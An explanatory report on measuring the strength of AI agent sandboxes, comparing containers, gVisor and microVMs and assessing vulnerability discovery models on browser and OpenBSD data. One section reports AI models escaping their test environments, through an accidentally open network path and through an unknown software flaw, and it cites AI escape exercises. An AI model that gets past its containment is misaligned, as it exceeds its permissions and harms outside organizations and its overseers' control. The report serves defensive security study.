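# Can the strength of an AI containment boundary be measured?

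## What an isolation boundary is and what its strength could mean

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to write code, run commands, read files and call services over a network, often before anyone has reviewed its actions. People who run agents therefore treat the agent's code as untrusted and execute it inside a containment boundary. The boundary is everything meant to keep the agent's actions inside a permitted environment, which engineers usually call a sandbox. It includes three parts: the mechanism that separates the agent's code from the host machine (the isolation layer), the configuration of that mechanism, and the services the agent may reach. An escape is any action by code inside the boundary that takes effect outside it without permission.

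An operator who sets up such an environment has to choose an isolation layer, usually a container, a userspace kernel or a microVM. A container is an isolated group of processes that shares the host's operating-system kernel, the core program that controls memory, files and devices. A userspace kernel is a program that handles most of the agent's kernel requests itself and passes few to the host. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Containers add the least overhead. Before accepting lower speed or higher memory use with one of the others, the operator would like to know how much harder it is to escape from than a container, preferably as a number.

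The literature mostly describes the strength of isolation with adjectives rather than measurements. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a system for running agents in microVMs, justifies its use of Firecracker, Amazon's microVM software, as the strongest isolation that still starts fast enough to give every job its own machine. Firecracker boots in the low hundreds of milliseconds, but the claim about its strength has no unit. *SideKernel* (2026), a paper on a microVM sandbox for Apple computers, takes it as settled that containers isolate less well than microVMs, but leaves open how Seatbelt, the policy-based sandbox built into macOS, would compare. The answer depends on the threat model (who the attacker is and what access they have) and on how well each mechanism is implemented. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviewed 39 papers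 and found that they almost never test isolation designs against one another on a shared benchmark.

### One file read, three routes

Suppose the agent's program has to read a file. A program cannot operate a disk by itself, so it issues a system call, a request to the operating-system kernel, and the kernel reads the file.

In a container, the host's own kernel receives that call. Several kernel features restrict it first. Namespaces give the container a private view of files and processes, and a filter called seccomp rejects any system call that is not on an approved list. If the call passes, the host kernel fetches the data. The same kernel enforces the rules and serves the untrusted program, which is why the developers of gVisor, an open-source userspace kernel, describe such a workload as "only one system call away from host compromise". A filter reduces the calls a program can make,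 but the program can still reach a flaw in the kernel code behind any permitted call. The list also has to fit the workload, because one generic enough for most programs exposes most of the kernel. Fitting the list is harder for agents. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (August 2025) that it was hard to predict which tools a model would need during a task.

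With gVisor, the agent's system call never reaches the host kernel. The software intercepts it and passes it to the Sentry, a program that reimplements the Linux system calls in Go, a language that rules out most memory errors. The Sentry handles some requests without involving the host. For example, when a process requests its own identification number, the Sentry looks it up in a private table. The Sentry cannot directly open files stored on the host, so it sends those requests to the Gofer, a companion process with slightly more privilege, which returns a handle to the open file. The Sentry then makes its own read call to the host kernel and passes the data back. The host kernel still does some work, but the agent's program does not control the arguments of the call. According to gVisor's developers, an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host kernel, which share no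 code, to break out. The extra steps take time, and *Are Unikernels Ready for Serverless on the Edge?* (2024) lists high overheads on system calls and slower input and output among gVisor's drawbacks.

In a microVM, the call goes to a guest kernel, a complete Linux kernel inside the virtual machine. If the guest kernel still holds the data in memory from an earlier read, nothing leaves the virtual machine. Otherwise the guest kernel addresses a virtual disk, the processor stops running guest code, and control passes to the host. On Linux, two components usually do the work there. KVM, a part of the host kernel, manages the virtual processors and memory, while an ordinary program, the virtual machine monitor, imitates devices such as disks and network cards. The monitor reads the file behind the virtual disk, again through a system call to the host kernel. According to Amazon Science's *How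 AWS's Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020), Firecracker's designers kept the monitor small by leaving out devices that server workloads do not need, such as USB ports and displays. The monitor can also run behind a tighter filter than a container's, because its developers know in advance which calls it will make.

So the host kernel can end up doing the read on every route. The routes differ in how much control the agent's program has over the final request and in what code lies between the program and the host kernel. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026), a comparison of five products, divides the path into four layers: the guest program, the guest kernel, a mediator (the monitor, the userspace kernel or the container runtime) and the host kernel. An escape to the host kernel has to pass through the mediator.

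gVisor's *Security Model* argues against ranking the types by the number of kernels on the path when it compares gVisor with a virtual machine. It says that much depends on what a given virtual machine exposes, because code in the host kernel that imitates a device can be more complex than a simple system call, and many monitors run without a filter. It adds that virtualization hardware alone does not make a system safe. The same project's introduction for security researchers nevertheless calls virtual machines "the gold standard of workload isolation". The two statements can both be true, since virtual machines differ, but neither gives the operator a number for a boundary's strength.

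### The isolation layer and the boundary as deployed

The choice between a container and a microVM determines only part of what an agent can do. Docker's *Isolation layers*, a manual page for the company's agent sandboxes, lists five layers: the hypervisor (the virtualization software), the network, the Docker Engine, the workspace and a credential proxy that handles secrets for the agent. Only the hypervisor layer depends on that choice.

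UK AISI divides isolation into three axes. Tooling isolation restricts which tools the model has and whether it can execute code. Host isolation prevents the model from escaping to the host system or compromising it. Network isolation controls the model's interactions with external systems, including the internet. An operator can be strict on one axis and lax on another, for example by running the model in a microVM with unrestricted internet access.

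According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, code that Claude runs in the company's chat service is isolated with gVisor, its coding tool uses the operating system's own sandboxing, and its desktop assistant for office work initially ran inside a full virtual machine. The company's engineers reported that the hypervisor, seccomp and gVisor had all been dependable, but that a proxy they had written themselves to restrict network destinations had failed. Files left the virtual machine through a destination that the proxy correctly recognised as permitted. Even an accurate measurement of the virtual machine's strength would not have revealed this weakness.

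The configuration can fail in the same way. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models under test had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. Someone had left internet access open in an environment that should have had none. Anthropic later wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the models had no need to "hack out" of anything. It has since counted four such incidents. Also in July 2026, OpenAI reported that its models had left a sealed test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. Both companies' cases were escapes, because code inside the boundary acted outside it without permission, but only OpenAI's involved a flaw that a better isolation layer might have lacked.

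Andronchik and Lokhmakov make a related distinction between an engine (the upstream code that does the isolating) and a product (the package an operator installs). A vendor can ship an old version of an otherwise sound engine, which exposes the operator to that version's flaws.

### Four meanings of strength

Even for a boundary that somebody has described completely, "how strong is it?" has at least four readings.

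The strength of an isolation boundary could mean how few flaws its software and configuration contain at a given moment. Nobody can observe the number of flaws directly, and people can count only those that someone has found.

Strength could mean the probability of an escape in a given period, which is what an insurer would want to know. That probability depends on the boundary and also on who tries to cross it, how often, and with what skill. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model broke into real systems, or about one run in 23,500. This is a measured frequency, but it is specific to the mix of tasks, models and network settings in those runs. The models went through an open path, so the isolation layer could have been much stronger or weaker without changing the figure.

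Strength may also mean the effort needed to escape, measured in working hours, money or computation. UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* (March 2026) uses working hours and computation. It rates the hardest tasks in a set of escape exercises at one to two hours for an experienced security professional, and it relates the models' success to their token budget, tokens being the units of text that a model processes.

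Finally, strength may mean the class of attacker that the boundary resists, in which case the answer is a description. Andronchik and Lokhmakov assume a single operator who runs untrusted code on their own trusted infrastructure. They exclude attacks between customers on shared machines, leaks through processor behaviour, attacks on the software that manages the sandboxes, and the live use of unpublished flaws, so a reader concerned about any of these needs other evidence.

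Two boundaries can rank differently under these readings, as in this invented example. Boundary A has two flaws, and an expert could find and use either in a day. It has no network connection and runs a minor internal job that faces one escape attempt a year. Boundary B has twenty flaws, each of which would take an expert sixty days to find and use. It runs code for the public, faces a hundred attempts a year, and lets the agent reach one outside storage service. A single short attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.05 against A and p = 0.002 against B. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one escape in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which gives 5% a year for A and about 18% for B.

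| Meaning of strength | Boundary A | Boundary B | Stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws present | 2 | 20 | A |
| Chance of an escape within a year | 5% | 18% | A |
| Expert work needed, from inside | 1 day | 60 days | B |
| Resists an expert with a week to spend | no | yes | B |
| Resists an attacker who has an account at the storage service | yes | no | A |

If the two boundaries swapped jobs, their ranking by yearly probability of failure would reverse, even with no change to their code. A would face a hundred attempts and almost certainly fail within the year (99.4%), while B would face one and fail with a probability of 0.2%. In the last two rows, each boundary resists an attacker that the other does not, so neither is stronger overall in this sense. The figure of sixty days likewise holds only for an attacker who works from inside, so any measure of effort must specify the attacker.

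### Flaws on record, rankings and validity

Much of the available data on software flaws comes from one public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), whose terms are easily confused. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone break a system's security policy. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability, whether to gain privileges, reach protected data or disrupt a service. A CVE is an entry in the catalogue. For example, CVE-2024-21626, which Rashidi checked against the US government's vulnerability database, records a flaw in runc, a program that starts containers and that many agent sandboxes depend on. The developers of runc have patched the flaw, so it remains only on machines that haven't been updated, but the entry is still in the catalogue.

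A vulnerability can exist for years without an entry, and some entries may describe flaws that nobody has written an exploit for. A mistake in one operator's settings, such as the open network path in Anthropic's tests, normally gets no entry because the catalogue lists flaws in products. A low count is therefore ambiguous. Andronchik and Lokhmakov examined five engines and found no published CVEs for one of them, libkrun. They did not rank it on that point and treated the zero as uninformative, because they had also found no upstream fuzzing (automated testing with masses of generated inputs) and no academic study of it.

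Their results rank each product as best, middle or worst on each of six properties. These ranks show which of two products does better on a property, but not by how much. First and second place may be nearly level or a hundredfold apart. A claim of "strongest isolation" likewise gives at most a rank. Adding the ranks across properties would treat every step as equal in size and every property as equal in weight, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov reject any combined score because operators weigh the properties differently. Measurements on a scale, such as expert hours or yearly probabilities, also show the size of a difference. Sixty days of expert work is sixty times one day, and an operator can weigh that difference against the drawback of a slower sandbox.

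A number on a proper scale can still measure the wrong thing. Its validity is the degree to which it measures the property it is said to measure, and this depends on the claim it is used to support. For example, a count of CVEs is a valid measure of how many flaws people have reported and catalogued. Using it to measure how many flaws are present, or how much effort an escape takes, requires separate evidence.

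*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) turns this dependence into a rule for test environments. It describes a sandbox as an experiment with eight components, including the boundary and the remaining risk, and lists fifteen dimensions on which its evidence can be strong or weak. A claim about deployment may be no stronger than the weakest dimension it depends on. In one of its examples, a complete record of the forces on a robot's gripper cannot support a claim of safe contact if the gripper's calibration file is missing. By the same rule, a precise measurement of host isolation cannot support the claim that an agent is contained if nobody has checked whether its network is closed.

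## Discovery curves tested on four web browsers

The report dates of a program's known flaws are mostly public. If reports arrive more and more slowly, few flaws may remain, and a curve drawn through the reports might show how many. A vulnerability discovery model is a formula for such a curve. It gives Ω(t), the cumulative number of vulnerabilities found in a product by time t after release, usually counted in months. The analyst picks a formula, adjusts its constants to fit the recorded counts as closely as possible, and extends the curve into the future.

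The approach comes from software engineering, where reliability growth models use failures seen in testing to forecast how often a program will fail later. In *Improving Vulnerability Discovery Models*, Ozment (2007) identified two outputs as particularly useful for security: the total number of vulnerabilities and the average time until somebody finds the next one. Subtracting the vulnerabilities already found from the total would give the number that remain, which is one thing people mean by strength.

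The most systematic test of these models used web browsers. Browsers have long public records, and some releases have well over a hundred known flaws, so the models are more likely to work on them than on an isolation layer with only a handful of recorded flaws.

### Eight formulas

| Model | Cumulative count Ω(t) | Discovery rate over time | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | At + B | constant | none |
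| Anderson thermodynamic | (k/γ) ln(t) + C | falls in proportion to 1/t | none |
| Logarithmic Poisson | β₀ ln(1 + β₁t) | falls, more and more slowly | none |
| Rescorla quadratic | At²/2 + Bt | changes by the same amount every month | none |
| Rescorla exponential | N(1 − e^(−λt)) | falls in proportion to the flaws left | N |
| Alhazmi-Malaiya logistic | B / (BCe^(−ABt) + 1) | rises, peaks, then falls | B |
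| Weibull | γ(1 − e^(−(t/β)^α)) | depends on α; can rise and then fall | γ |
| Folded | (γ/2)[erf((t − τ)/(√2σ)) + erf((t + τ)/(√2σ))] | follows a bell curve folded over at t = 0 | γ |

Apart from t and e, the letters stand for constants that the analyst estimates from the data, and the same letter can stand for different constants in different rows. The function erf gives the area under a bell curve.

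The linear model assumes only a steady rate of discovery. *Modeling the Vulnerability Discovery Process* (Alhazmi and Malaiya, 2005) sets out the theory behind the thermodynamic model, which the security researcher Ross Anderson proposed. Anderson argued, by analogy with thermodynamics, that if testers remove every flaw they encounter and never introduce a new one, the probability of a failure on the next test after t tests is at most k/t. Treating that limit as the actual value, and dividing by γ because ordinary users trigger fewer failures than professional testers do, gives a discovery rate of k/(γt). Summing that rate over time produces the logarithm in the table. The curve rises fastest just after release and then keeps slowing, but it never levels off. The logarithmic Poisson model, also borrowed from reliability engineering, has nearly the same shape.

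Rescorla (2005), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, fitted two models to test whether searching for vulnerabilities was doing measurable good. The exponential model assumes a fixed pool of N flaws. Its discovery rate is λ(N − Ω), where Ω is the number already found, so discovery slows with each flaw found and the cumulative count flattens as it approaches N. In the quadratic model, the discovery rate rises or falls in a straight line, so the cumulative count follows a parabola.

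Alhazmi and Malaiya objected that the thermodynamic, logarithmic and Rescorla models all take the effort spent on testing to be stable. In practice, they argued, people search hardest in software that is popular, because a flaw there is worth more to attackers and more urgent for defenders. Their own model starts from this equation for the discovery rate:

dΩ/dt = AΩ(B − Ω)

The factor (B − Ω) shrinks as the undiscovered flaws run out. The factor Ω grows over time and represents the software's increasing share of users and the attention it attracts. Solving the equation gives the logistic formula, an S-shaped curve with three phases. In the learning phase, few people know the product and reports come slowly. In the linear phase, the product is popular, its investigators know it well, and reports arrive at a high, nearly steady rate. In the saturation phase, fewer flaws remain, users move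 to a newer product, and the curve flattens. Discovery peaks at AB²/4 vulnerabilities a month, when half of the eventual total has been found.

### The Firefox 3.0 curve and its ceiling

Nguyen and Massacci (2013), in *A Systematically Empirical Evaluation of Vulnerability Discovery Models*, published a fit that shows how the formula works. They took the first 30 months of entries for Firefox 3.0 in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the US government's expanded version of the CVE catalogue, and obtained B = 183, C = 0.078 and A = 0.001. Then AB = 0.183 and BC = 14.27, so

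Ω(t) = 183 / (14.27e^(−0.183t) + 1)

At month 0 the exponential term equals 1, so the curve starts at 183/15.27, or about 12 vulnerabilities. At month 12 the term has fallen to 0.111, which gives 183/2.59, or about 71. At month 30 it is 0.004 and the count is about 173. Discovery peaks between months 14 and 15 at roughly eight vulnerabilities a month and falls below two a month by month 30. These values are approximate because the published A has only one significant digit. The 12 vulnerabilities at month 0 come from the formula, because a logistic curve can't start at zero when its growth is proportional to the number already found.

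The ceiling, B, is 183, so on this fit people would find about ten more vulnerabilities after month 30. The browser could contain more flaws than that, because Alhazmi and Malaiya define B as the number of vulnerabilities that people will eventually find. They say the curve flattens because the pool of flaws shrinks and because people lose interest in an ageing product, and either cause would produce the same curve.

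Mozilla's public reports gave 253 security bugs for Firefox 2.0. Massacci and Nguyen (2010), in *Which is the Right Source for Vulnerability Studies?*, found 423 by tracing security fixes back through the browser's code history to see which releases had contained the faulty code. Once Mozilla stops supporting a version, its developers no longer check whether newly reported flaws affect it, so the published record for that version levels off even though people go on finding flaws in code it shares with later releases.

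The ceiling can also depend almost entirely on the choice of formula. Alhazmi and Malaiya fitted several models to Windows XP, which had 88 known vulnerabilities at the time. The logistic and exponential models both passed their test of fit comfortably. The logistic ceiling was about 108 vulnerabilities, which would leave about 20 undiscovered, while the exponential ceiling was about 5,629, which would leave about 5,500. Reports were still arriving at a nearly constant rate, so the ceiling could not be determined from the data.

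Nguyen and Massacci judged each fit with the chi-squared test. For each month, the test squares the gap between the observed and expected counts and divides it by the expected count, then adds up the results. The sum is converted to a p-value, the probability of a mismatch at least that large if the curve were correct. They called a fit good at p = 0.80 or above, rejected it below 0.05, and treated anything between as inconclusive. The logistic curve for Firefox 3.0 scored 0.993. The same formula scored 0.417 when refitted to the first 30 months of Firefox 2.0, which is inconclusive, and 0.0001 for Firefox 1.0, which is a rejection. The results varied this much even though the three releases came from the same organisation and codebase, so a good fit on one release is weak evidence that the formula will fit the next.

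Even a p-value of 0.993 means only that the data give no reason to reject the curve, and other curves may fit equally well. The test also uses cumulative totals. Because each total includes all the earlier months, a smooth curve can stay close to the totals while missing most of the month-to-month variation.

### The independent test

Nguyen and Massacci tested all eight models because the evidence for each came mainly from the people who had proposed it. They used 30 major browser releases: twelve of Chrome, eight of Firefox, five of Internet Explorer and five of Safari. They counted each release's vulnerabilities in up to five ways, which gave them 96 data sets. They then cut each data set into samples of increasing length, covering the first six months after release, the first seven, and so on up to July 2012. Internet Explorer 4.0 was 182 months old by then, so a single data set for it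 produced 177 samples. In total there were 4,063 samples and, with eight models fitted to each, 32,504 curves. Neighbouring samples share all but one month of data, so the independent evidence is closer to 30 releases than to 4,063 samples.

Their quality score for a model is the share of samples that it fits, with a weight ω between 0 and 1 for the inconclusive cases:

quality = (good fits + ω × inconclusive fits) / all fits

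Over 3,895 samples, the logistic model had 1,526 good fits and 1,463 inconclusive ones, and failed on the remaining 906. Its quality is therefore 0.39 if inconclusive fits count for nothing, 0.58 if they count half, and 0.77 if they count in full. According to Nguyen and Massacci, the people who proposed the models usually counted inconclusive fits in full. Nguyen and Massacci counted them half, and rejected a model if its score fell below 0.5. All three scores overstate the model's quality, because the analyst re-estimates A, B and C for every sample. A quality of 0.58 shows that some logistic curve often fits past data, but not that any one curve will keep fitting later data.

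Nguyen and Massacci rejected two models outright. When they fitted the models to the full record of each release, the thermodynamic model failed on about 90% of releases and the quadratic on about 70%. They took the thermodynamic model's failure as evidence that security flaws and ordinary bugs follow different laws. The model assumes discovery is fastest at the start, but people have to learn a new product before they find many security flaws in it.

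The other six models were adequate for the first year after release. The exponential model dropped below the threshold after about month 15, and the linear and logarithmic models declined as releases approached three years old. The three models that can take an S shape (logistic, Weibull and folded) stayed adequate the longest, but they had also fallen below 0.5 by about month 48.

To test a curve's predictions, Nguyen and Massacci fitted it at a given age, held its constants fixed, and compared it with the counts from the following months. They averaged the scores over the forecast period and again required an average of at least 0.5.

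| Length of forecast | Adequate for a release under a year old | Adequate for a release two to three years old |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | linear, logistic, logarithmic | logistic, Weibull, folded |
| 6 months | linear only | logistic, Weibull, folded |
| 12 months | none clearly; linear close to the threshold | logistic, Weibull, folded |
| 24 months | none | none |

In direct comparisons between the models, the linear model was best for releases up to 12 months old, and the logistic model was best from month 13 to month 36. The study's peer-reviewed journal version, *An empirical methodology to evaluate vulnerability discovery models* (2014), reported the same ranking.

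During a release's first year, the linear model fits best, but it gives only the rate of reports. A straight line never levels off, so it can't provide the total needed to estimate how many flaws remain. An S-shaped curve can, but it fits only once a release is old enough, and Nguyen and Massacci observed that most recent browser releases lived for less than a year.

### What counts as one vulnerability

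Nguyen and Massacci designed their method to remove three biases from earlier studies, the most basic being that those studies had not defined what they counted as one vulnerability. A memory flaw in Firefox 13 has one entry in Mozilla's security advisories, three in Mozilla's bug tracker and three in the NVD, so it could add one or three to the curve. *An Independent Validation of Vulnerability Discovery Models* (Nguyen and Massacci, 2012), their earlier study of 17 releases, gives the example of a group of Firefox flaws that amounts to six vulnerabilities when counted by advisory, ten by NVD entry and fourteen by bug report.

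The databases differ because they serve different readers. A developer needs one report for each piece of faulty code, whereas a user only needs to know which update to install. Even careful definitions don't settle every case. Ozment asked how to count a faulty calculation that a programmer has copied to another part of the program. He preferred to count each instance as a separate vulnerability, which makes two, but noted that other writers had counted all instances of a mistake as one.

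AI tools have widened the gap between possible vulnerability counts. In April 2026 Mozilla released Firefox 150 with fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found. The official advisory for that release lists only 41 CVE entries, three of which bundle many separate memory bugs under one identifier, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*. Curves based on CVE entries and on code defects would differ more than sixfold for this release. Automated searches can also report the same flaw repeatedly. In *SWE-Test* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that look for vulnerabilities, five configurations made 18 detections, but only 13 bugs remained after the researchers merged detections with the same underlying issue or fix.

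Another bias comes from pooling versions. Several earlier studies treated all releases of a browser or web server as one product, but successive versions of Firefox could differ in 30% or more of their code. When Nguyen and Massacci plotted Firefox 1.0 and 1.5 together, the combined curve had a trend that neither version had alone. When they plotted six Chrome releases separately, each from its release date, the curves spread out in different directions. They also found that the curve for long-lived software could level off more than once, with a new run of discoveries after each pause, and suggested that code inherited by later versions was the cause. Anyone who fitted a ceiling to the curve during one of those pauses would have concluded too early that there were no more vulnerabilities to find.

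The remaining bias was to fit a model to the whole record and treat a good fit as success. A formula with three adjustable constants can fit many different histories. Alhazmi and Malaiya had warned that a model that fits well won't necessarily predict well, and Ozment called fit only a precondition for the test that matters, predictive accuracy. Nguyen and Massacci therefore stopped adjusting their curves before checking them.

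Ozment also objected that the models treat each discovery as independent, although a researcher who finds one flaw often looks for similar ones nearby, and a new technique can expose many related flaws at once. In Ozment (2005), *Software Security Growth Modeling*, seven reliability models applied to 54 months of data from the operating system OpenBSD passed their applicability tests only after Ozment left out the dependent discoveries. Choosing better data only partly answers this objection, because clusters of related flaws are common in real records and an analyst has to either violate the assumption or discard data.

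### Curves that include effort

If interest in a product drives the rate of reports, the model should include a measure of that interest. Alhazmi and Malaiya had already proposed a version that replaced calendar time with the total time people spent using the software. They reported that it fitted very well, but the usage data were very hard to collect. Later researchers tried other stand-ins for effort, such as the number of people reporting flaws.

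Sorrentino, Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Covariate Software Vulnerability Discovery Model to Support Cybersecurity Test & Evaluation*, recorded the effort directly. They searched a practice web application, full of deliberate flaws, in eight sessions of about five hours and found 43 vulnerabilities. For each session they noted the seconds spent with two testing tools and on manual inspection. These three times are the covariates, additional measurements that help to explain the count. Their model gives each undiscovered flaw a baseline chance h of turning up in a session. It then adjusts that chance for the work done:

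chance of discovery = 1 − (1 − h)^g, where g = e^(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃)

Here x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the three times, and each β expresses how much a second of that activity contributes. When g is 1 the chance equals h, and more work of a productive kind raises it. Multiplying the probability of discovery in each session by ω, the number of flaws that unlimited testing would reveal, and adding up the sessions gives the expected cumulative count. (This ω has nothing to do with the weight in the quality score.)

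The best version of this model had a squared error of 0.89 over the eight sessions, against 34.29 for the logistic model with equal five-hour intervals. Part of the gain came from a better measure of time. When Sorrentino and colleagues kept the logistic formula but replaced the five-hour intervals with the total recorded tool time, its error fell to 21.56. This result supports the idea that effort explains discoveries better than elapsed time does.

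The experiment is small. The best-fitting version has six adjustable constants for eight data points, so a close fit was almost certain, and its predictions were tested on only one session. Sorrentino and colleagues tried eight versions of the baseline chance, one of which did worse than the plain logistic model. The recorded times total 43 minutes out of about 40 hours of work. For manual inspection, they timed how long it took to navigate back to a flaw they had already found, not the original search. This method could record one minute for an expert who spent three weeks looking for a way through a virtual machine monitor.

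### A curve for an isolation-based operating system

The study closest to a containment boundary is recent. De Gregorio (2026), in *Qubes OS Security in the Public Record*, analysed 109 security bulletins, published between 2011 and 2025, for an operating system that runs applications and device drivers in separate virtual machines. The separation depends on Xen, a hypervisor. De Gregorio fitted four discovery models, including the logistic and the exponential, to the yearly numbers of new bulletins, which avoids the flattering effect of cumulative totals. The best description came from another S-shaped formula, the Yamada model:

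Ω(t) = a[1 − (1 + bt)e^(−bt)]

De Gregorio then made ten forecasts, each one year ahead, and compared them with simple rules. The average of the previous three years missed the next year's count by a mean of 2.67 bulletins, the Yamada model by 2.68, and the logistic model by 4.88. Ten forecasts are too few to prove that the Yamada model and the three-year average are equally good, but they give no reason to prefer the Yamada model.

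The ceiling, a, was much less certain than the forecasts. Its fitted value was 240.8 bulletins, with a 95% interval from about 160 to 729. With 109 already published, that leaves about 50 to 620 to come. De Gregorio also fitted a second series, which counted 147 individual vulnerabilities. The logistic model described that series best, with a ceiling of about 156. Taken literally, the two ceilings mean Qubes would end up with more bulletins than vulnerabilities, although a bulletin often covers several vulnerabilities. This reversal resulted from the definition of a vulnerability and the choice of formula together.

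De Gregorio attributed 87 of the 109 Qubes bulletins to Xen, processors or other outside components, and only 22 to the project's own code, so the curve mostly reflects flaws that originated outside the project. Of the 73 bulletins since 2018, 23 concerned transient execution, a class of processor weakness in which instructions that the chip runs ahead of time can leak data. No bulletins before 2018 concerned it, so a curve fitted in 2017 could not have predicted them. The weaknesses had been present in processors long before then, and De Gregorio attributes the bulletins to waves of outside research rather than to less care by Qubes developers.

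Frequent updates create another difficulty. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) notes that classical models assume a finite number of flaws, which suits stable software, whereas continuously updated systems acquire new flaws through releases, changed dependencies and configuration drift. The paper adds a term for these new flaws, so its model has no fixed total to estimate. The question becomes whether people find and repair flaws faster than new ones arrive. The paper supports its model with a synthetic simulation, so nobody has yet shown that it predicts a real discovery record.

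### From reports to difficulty

A discovery curve forecasts how many reports will arrive, which helps a team plan its patching. The logistic model does this tolerably well for a browser release in its second or third year. An operator choosing between a container and a microVM instead wants to know how hard the next flaw is to find and use. Because the curve plots reports against calendar time, it can be used to judge this only if the amount of searching per month is known or constant.

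Suppose two isolation layers each have ten flaws, reported on the same dates over two years. Specialists spent 10,000 hours examining one layer and 100 hours examining the other. Both layers have the same discovery curve and the same fitted ceiling, but a flaw took an average of 1,000 hours to find in the first layer and ten in the second. Public databases record the dates but not the hours. The dates are also imperfect. Ozment noted that the models use the date a flaw was reported, which may be much later than the date it was discovered. He had proposed that customers use discovery models to compare the security of two systems, but by 2007 he had withdrawn the proposal as premature.

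Firefox has since provided a real example of search effort changing over a short time. According to Mozilla's account, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), a scan with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148. Two releases later, the stronger Mythos model accounted for 271 fixes in Firefox 150. The number rose about twelvefold because a more capable model had searched the browser, not because the browser had become that much weaker. A discovery curve based only on the date cannot represent that change in search effort.

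Unlike browsers, isolation layers have a shortage of data. Nguyen and Massacci required at least five monthly data points per sample, and their chi-squared test needs an expected count of at least five in every period. A layer with two to five known flaws in total barely reaches that count by the end of its record, if at all. The logistic formula has three constants, so a curve fitted to three reports could pass close to every point and still be no help in predicting the fourth. Comparing the totals doesn't help much either. If two layers had the same underlying rate of reports and seven reports between them, chance alone would produce a split of five to two or wider about 45% of the time.

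## OpenBSD and Firefox: does the past rate of discovery predict the future one?

An operator who distrusts fitted curves might still infer that few flaws remain in a product if people report fewer every year. This inference assumes depletion, meaning that each patch removes a flaw from a limited stock. If that assumption holds, a long period with few reported flaws in an isolation layer is evidence of its strength.

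Two security specialists disagreed on Bugtraq, a mailing list for vulnerability reports, about whether a product's past vulnerabilities indicate how secure it is. Christey (2006), in *On product vulnerability history and vulnerability complexity*, wrote that a long history of bugs does not show how secure a product is now compared with others. Christey preferred to ask who had audited the software, how extensively, and how complex the flaws they found were. Cowan (2006) replied that past performance is often one of the best predictors available, because a product's security changes only when something external intervenes, such as a new maintainer, and even then gradually. The operating system OpenBSD and the browser Firefox have records long enough to test both views.

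### Rescorla's search for a decline

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, Rescorla looked for signs that the number of undiscovered flaws falls as people find and fix them. The usual case for hunting flaws depends on this, because it assumes that defenders' finds leave fewer for attackers.

The data came from ICAT, the US government index that later became the National Vulnerability Database. Rescorla examined four operating-system releases with between 39 and 111 known flaws each. Neither a straight line nor an exponential curve fitted to the data showed a significant decline in the rate of discovery for any release, and the line for Windows NT 4.0 rose slightly. Rescorla then grouped flaws by the year in which the first affected version came out. Of the four yearly groups, only 1999 showed a clear decline.

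When Rescorla pooled all the flaws, the discovery rate did fall with age, but pooling exaggerates the decline because the records covered only 1997 to 2002. Software released in 2000, for example, could not yet have had a five-year-old flaw. Even with the decline exaggerated, the fit implied that half of the flaws would still be undiscovered after about 34 months.

Rescorla concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery. This is weaker than showing that the rate was constant, since a moderate decline could easily go unnoticed among a few dozen flaws. The study also had no measure of how hard people were searching other than the number of flaws they found, which was the quantity Rescorla was trying to explain.

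The dates were also a weakness, because ICAT listed the versions that a flaw affected but not when the faulty code entered the program. Rescorla instead used the release date of the oldest version listed. People who report flaws often check only recent versions, which makes old flaws look newer than they are.

### OpenBSD flaws traced to their first release

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), used the source code to date flaws instead. They chose OpenBSD because its developers had long put security first. They reasoned that if such a project showed no decline in the rate of discovery, less careful projects presumably wouldn't either.

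They merged OpenBSD's own security notices with four public databases and obtained 140 vulnerabilities for the seven and a half years from May 1998. For each one, they searched the version history for the repair and dated the flaw's "death" to the first attempted repair or the public report, whichever came earlier. They then read back through older versions of the code to find where the flaw had entered, and dated its "birth" to the first release that contained it. When in doubt, they chose the earliest possible date.

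Of the 140 flaws, 87 (62%) were already present in version 2.3, the first release studied. Ozment and Schechter called these flaws foundational. The old code was apparently no worse than the new code, because at least 61% of the lines in version 3.7, the last release studied, were also unchanged since version 2.3. The median lifetime of a foundational flaw was at least 2.6 years, and could be longer because this figure leaves out flaws that nobody had yet found.

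Ozment and Schechter, unlike Rescorla, found a significant decline in the rate of reporting. People reported 58 foundational flaws in the first half of the study and 28 in the second, and the 95% intervals around the two counts (43 to 73 and 18 to 38) do not overlap. A forecast for the second half based on the first half's rate would have been about twice the actual number.

Ozment and Schechter also fitted seven models from reliability engineering. Only Musa's logarithmic model passed their tests of fit and one-step-ahead prediction. Under this model, the expected rate fell from one report every 20 days to one every 42 days. They also used it to estimate that people had found 67.6% of all foundational flaws, which would leave about 42 undiscovered. This estimate is less reliable than the finding that the rate fell, because a logarithmic curve has no upper limit and so gives no total from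 which to calculate a percentage.

Ozment's other work on OpenBSD supports a cautious reading of the analysis. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005) predicted that OpenBSD's flaws would be depleted faster. A note on that paper now directs readers to use the 2006 results instead, in which depletion starts later and proceeds more slowly. In a dissertation, Ozment did not fit any discovery model to the OpenBSD data because the discoveries depended on one another, but still found evidence that the rate was falling.

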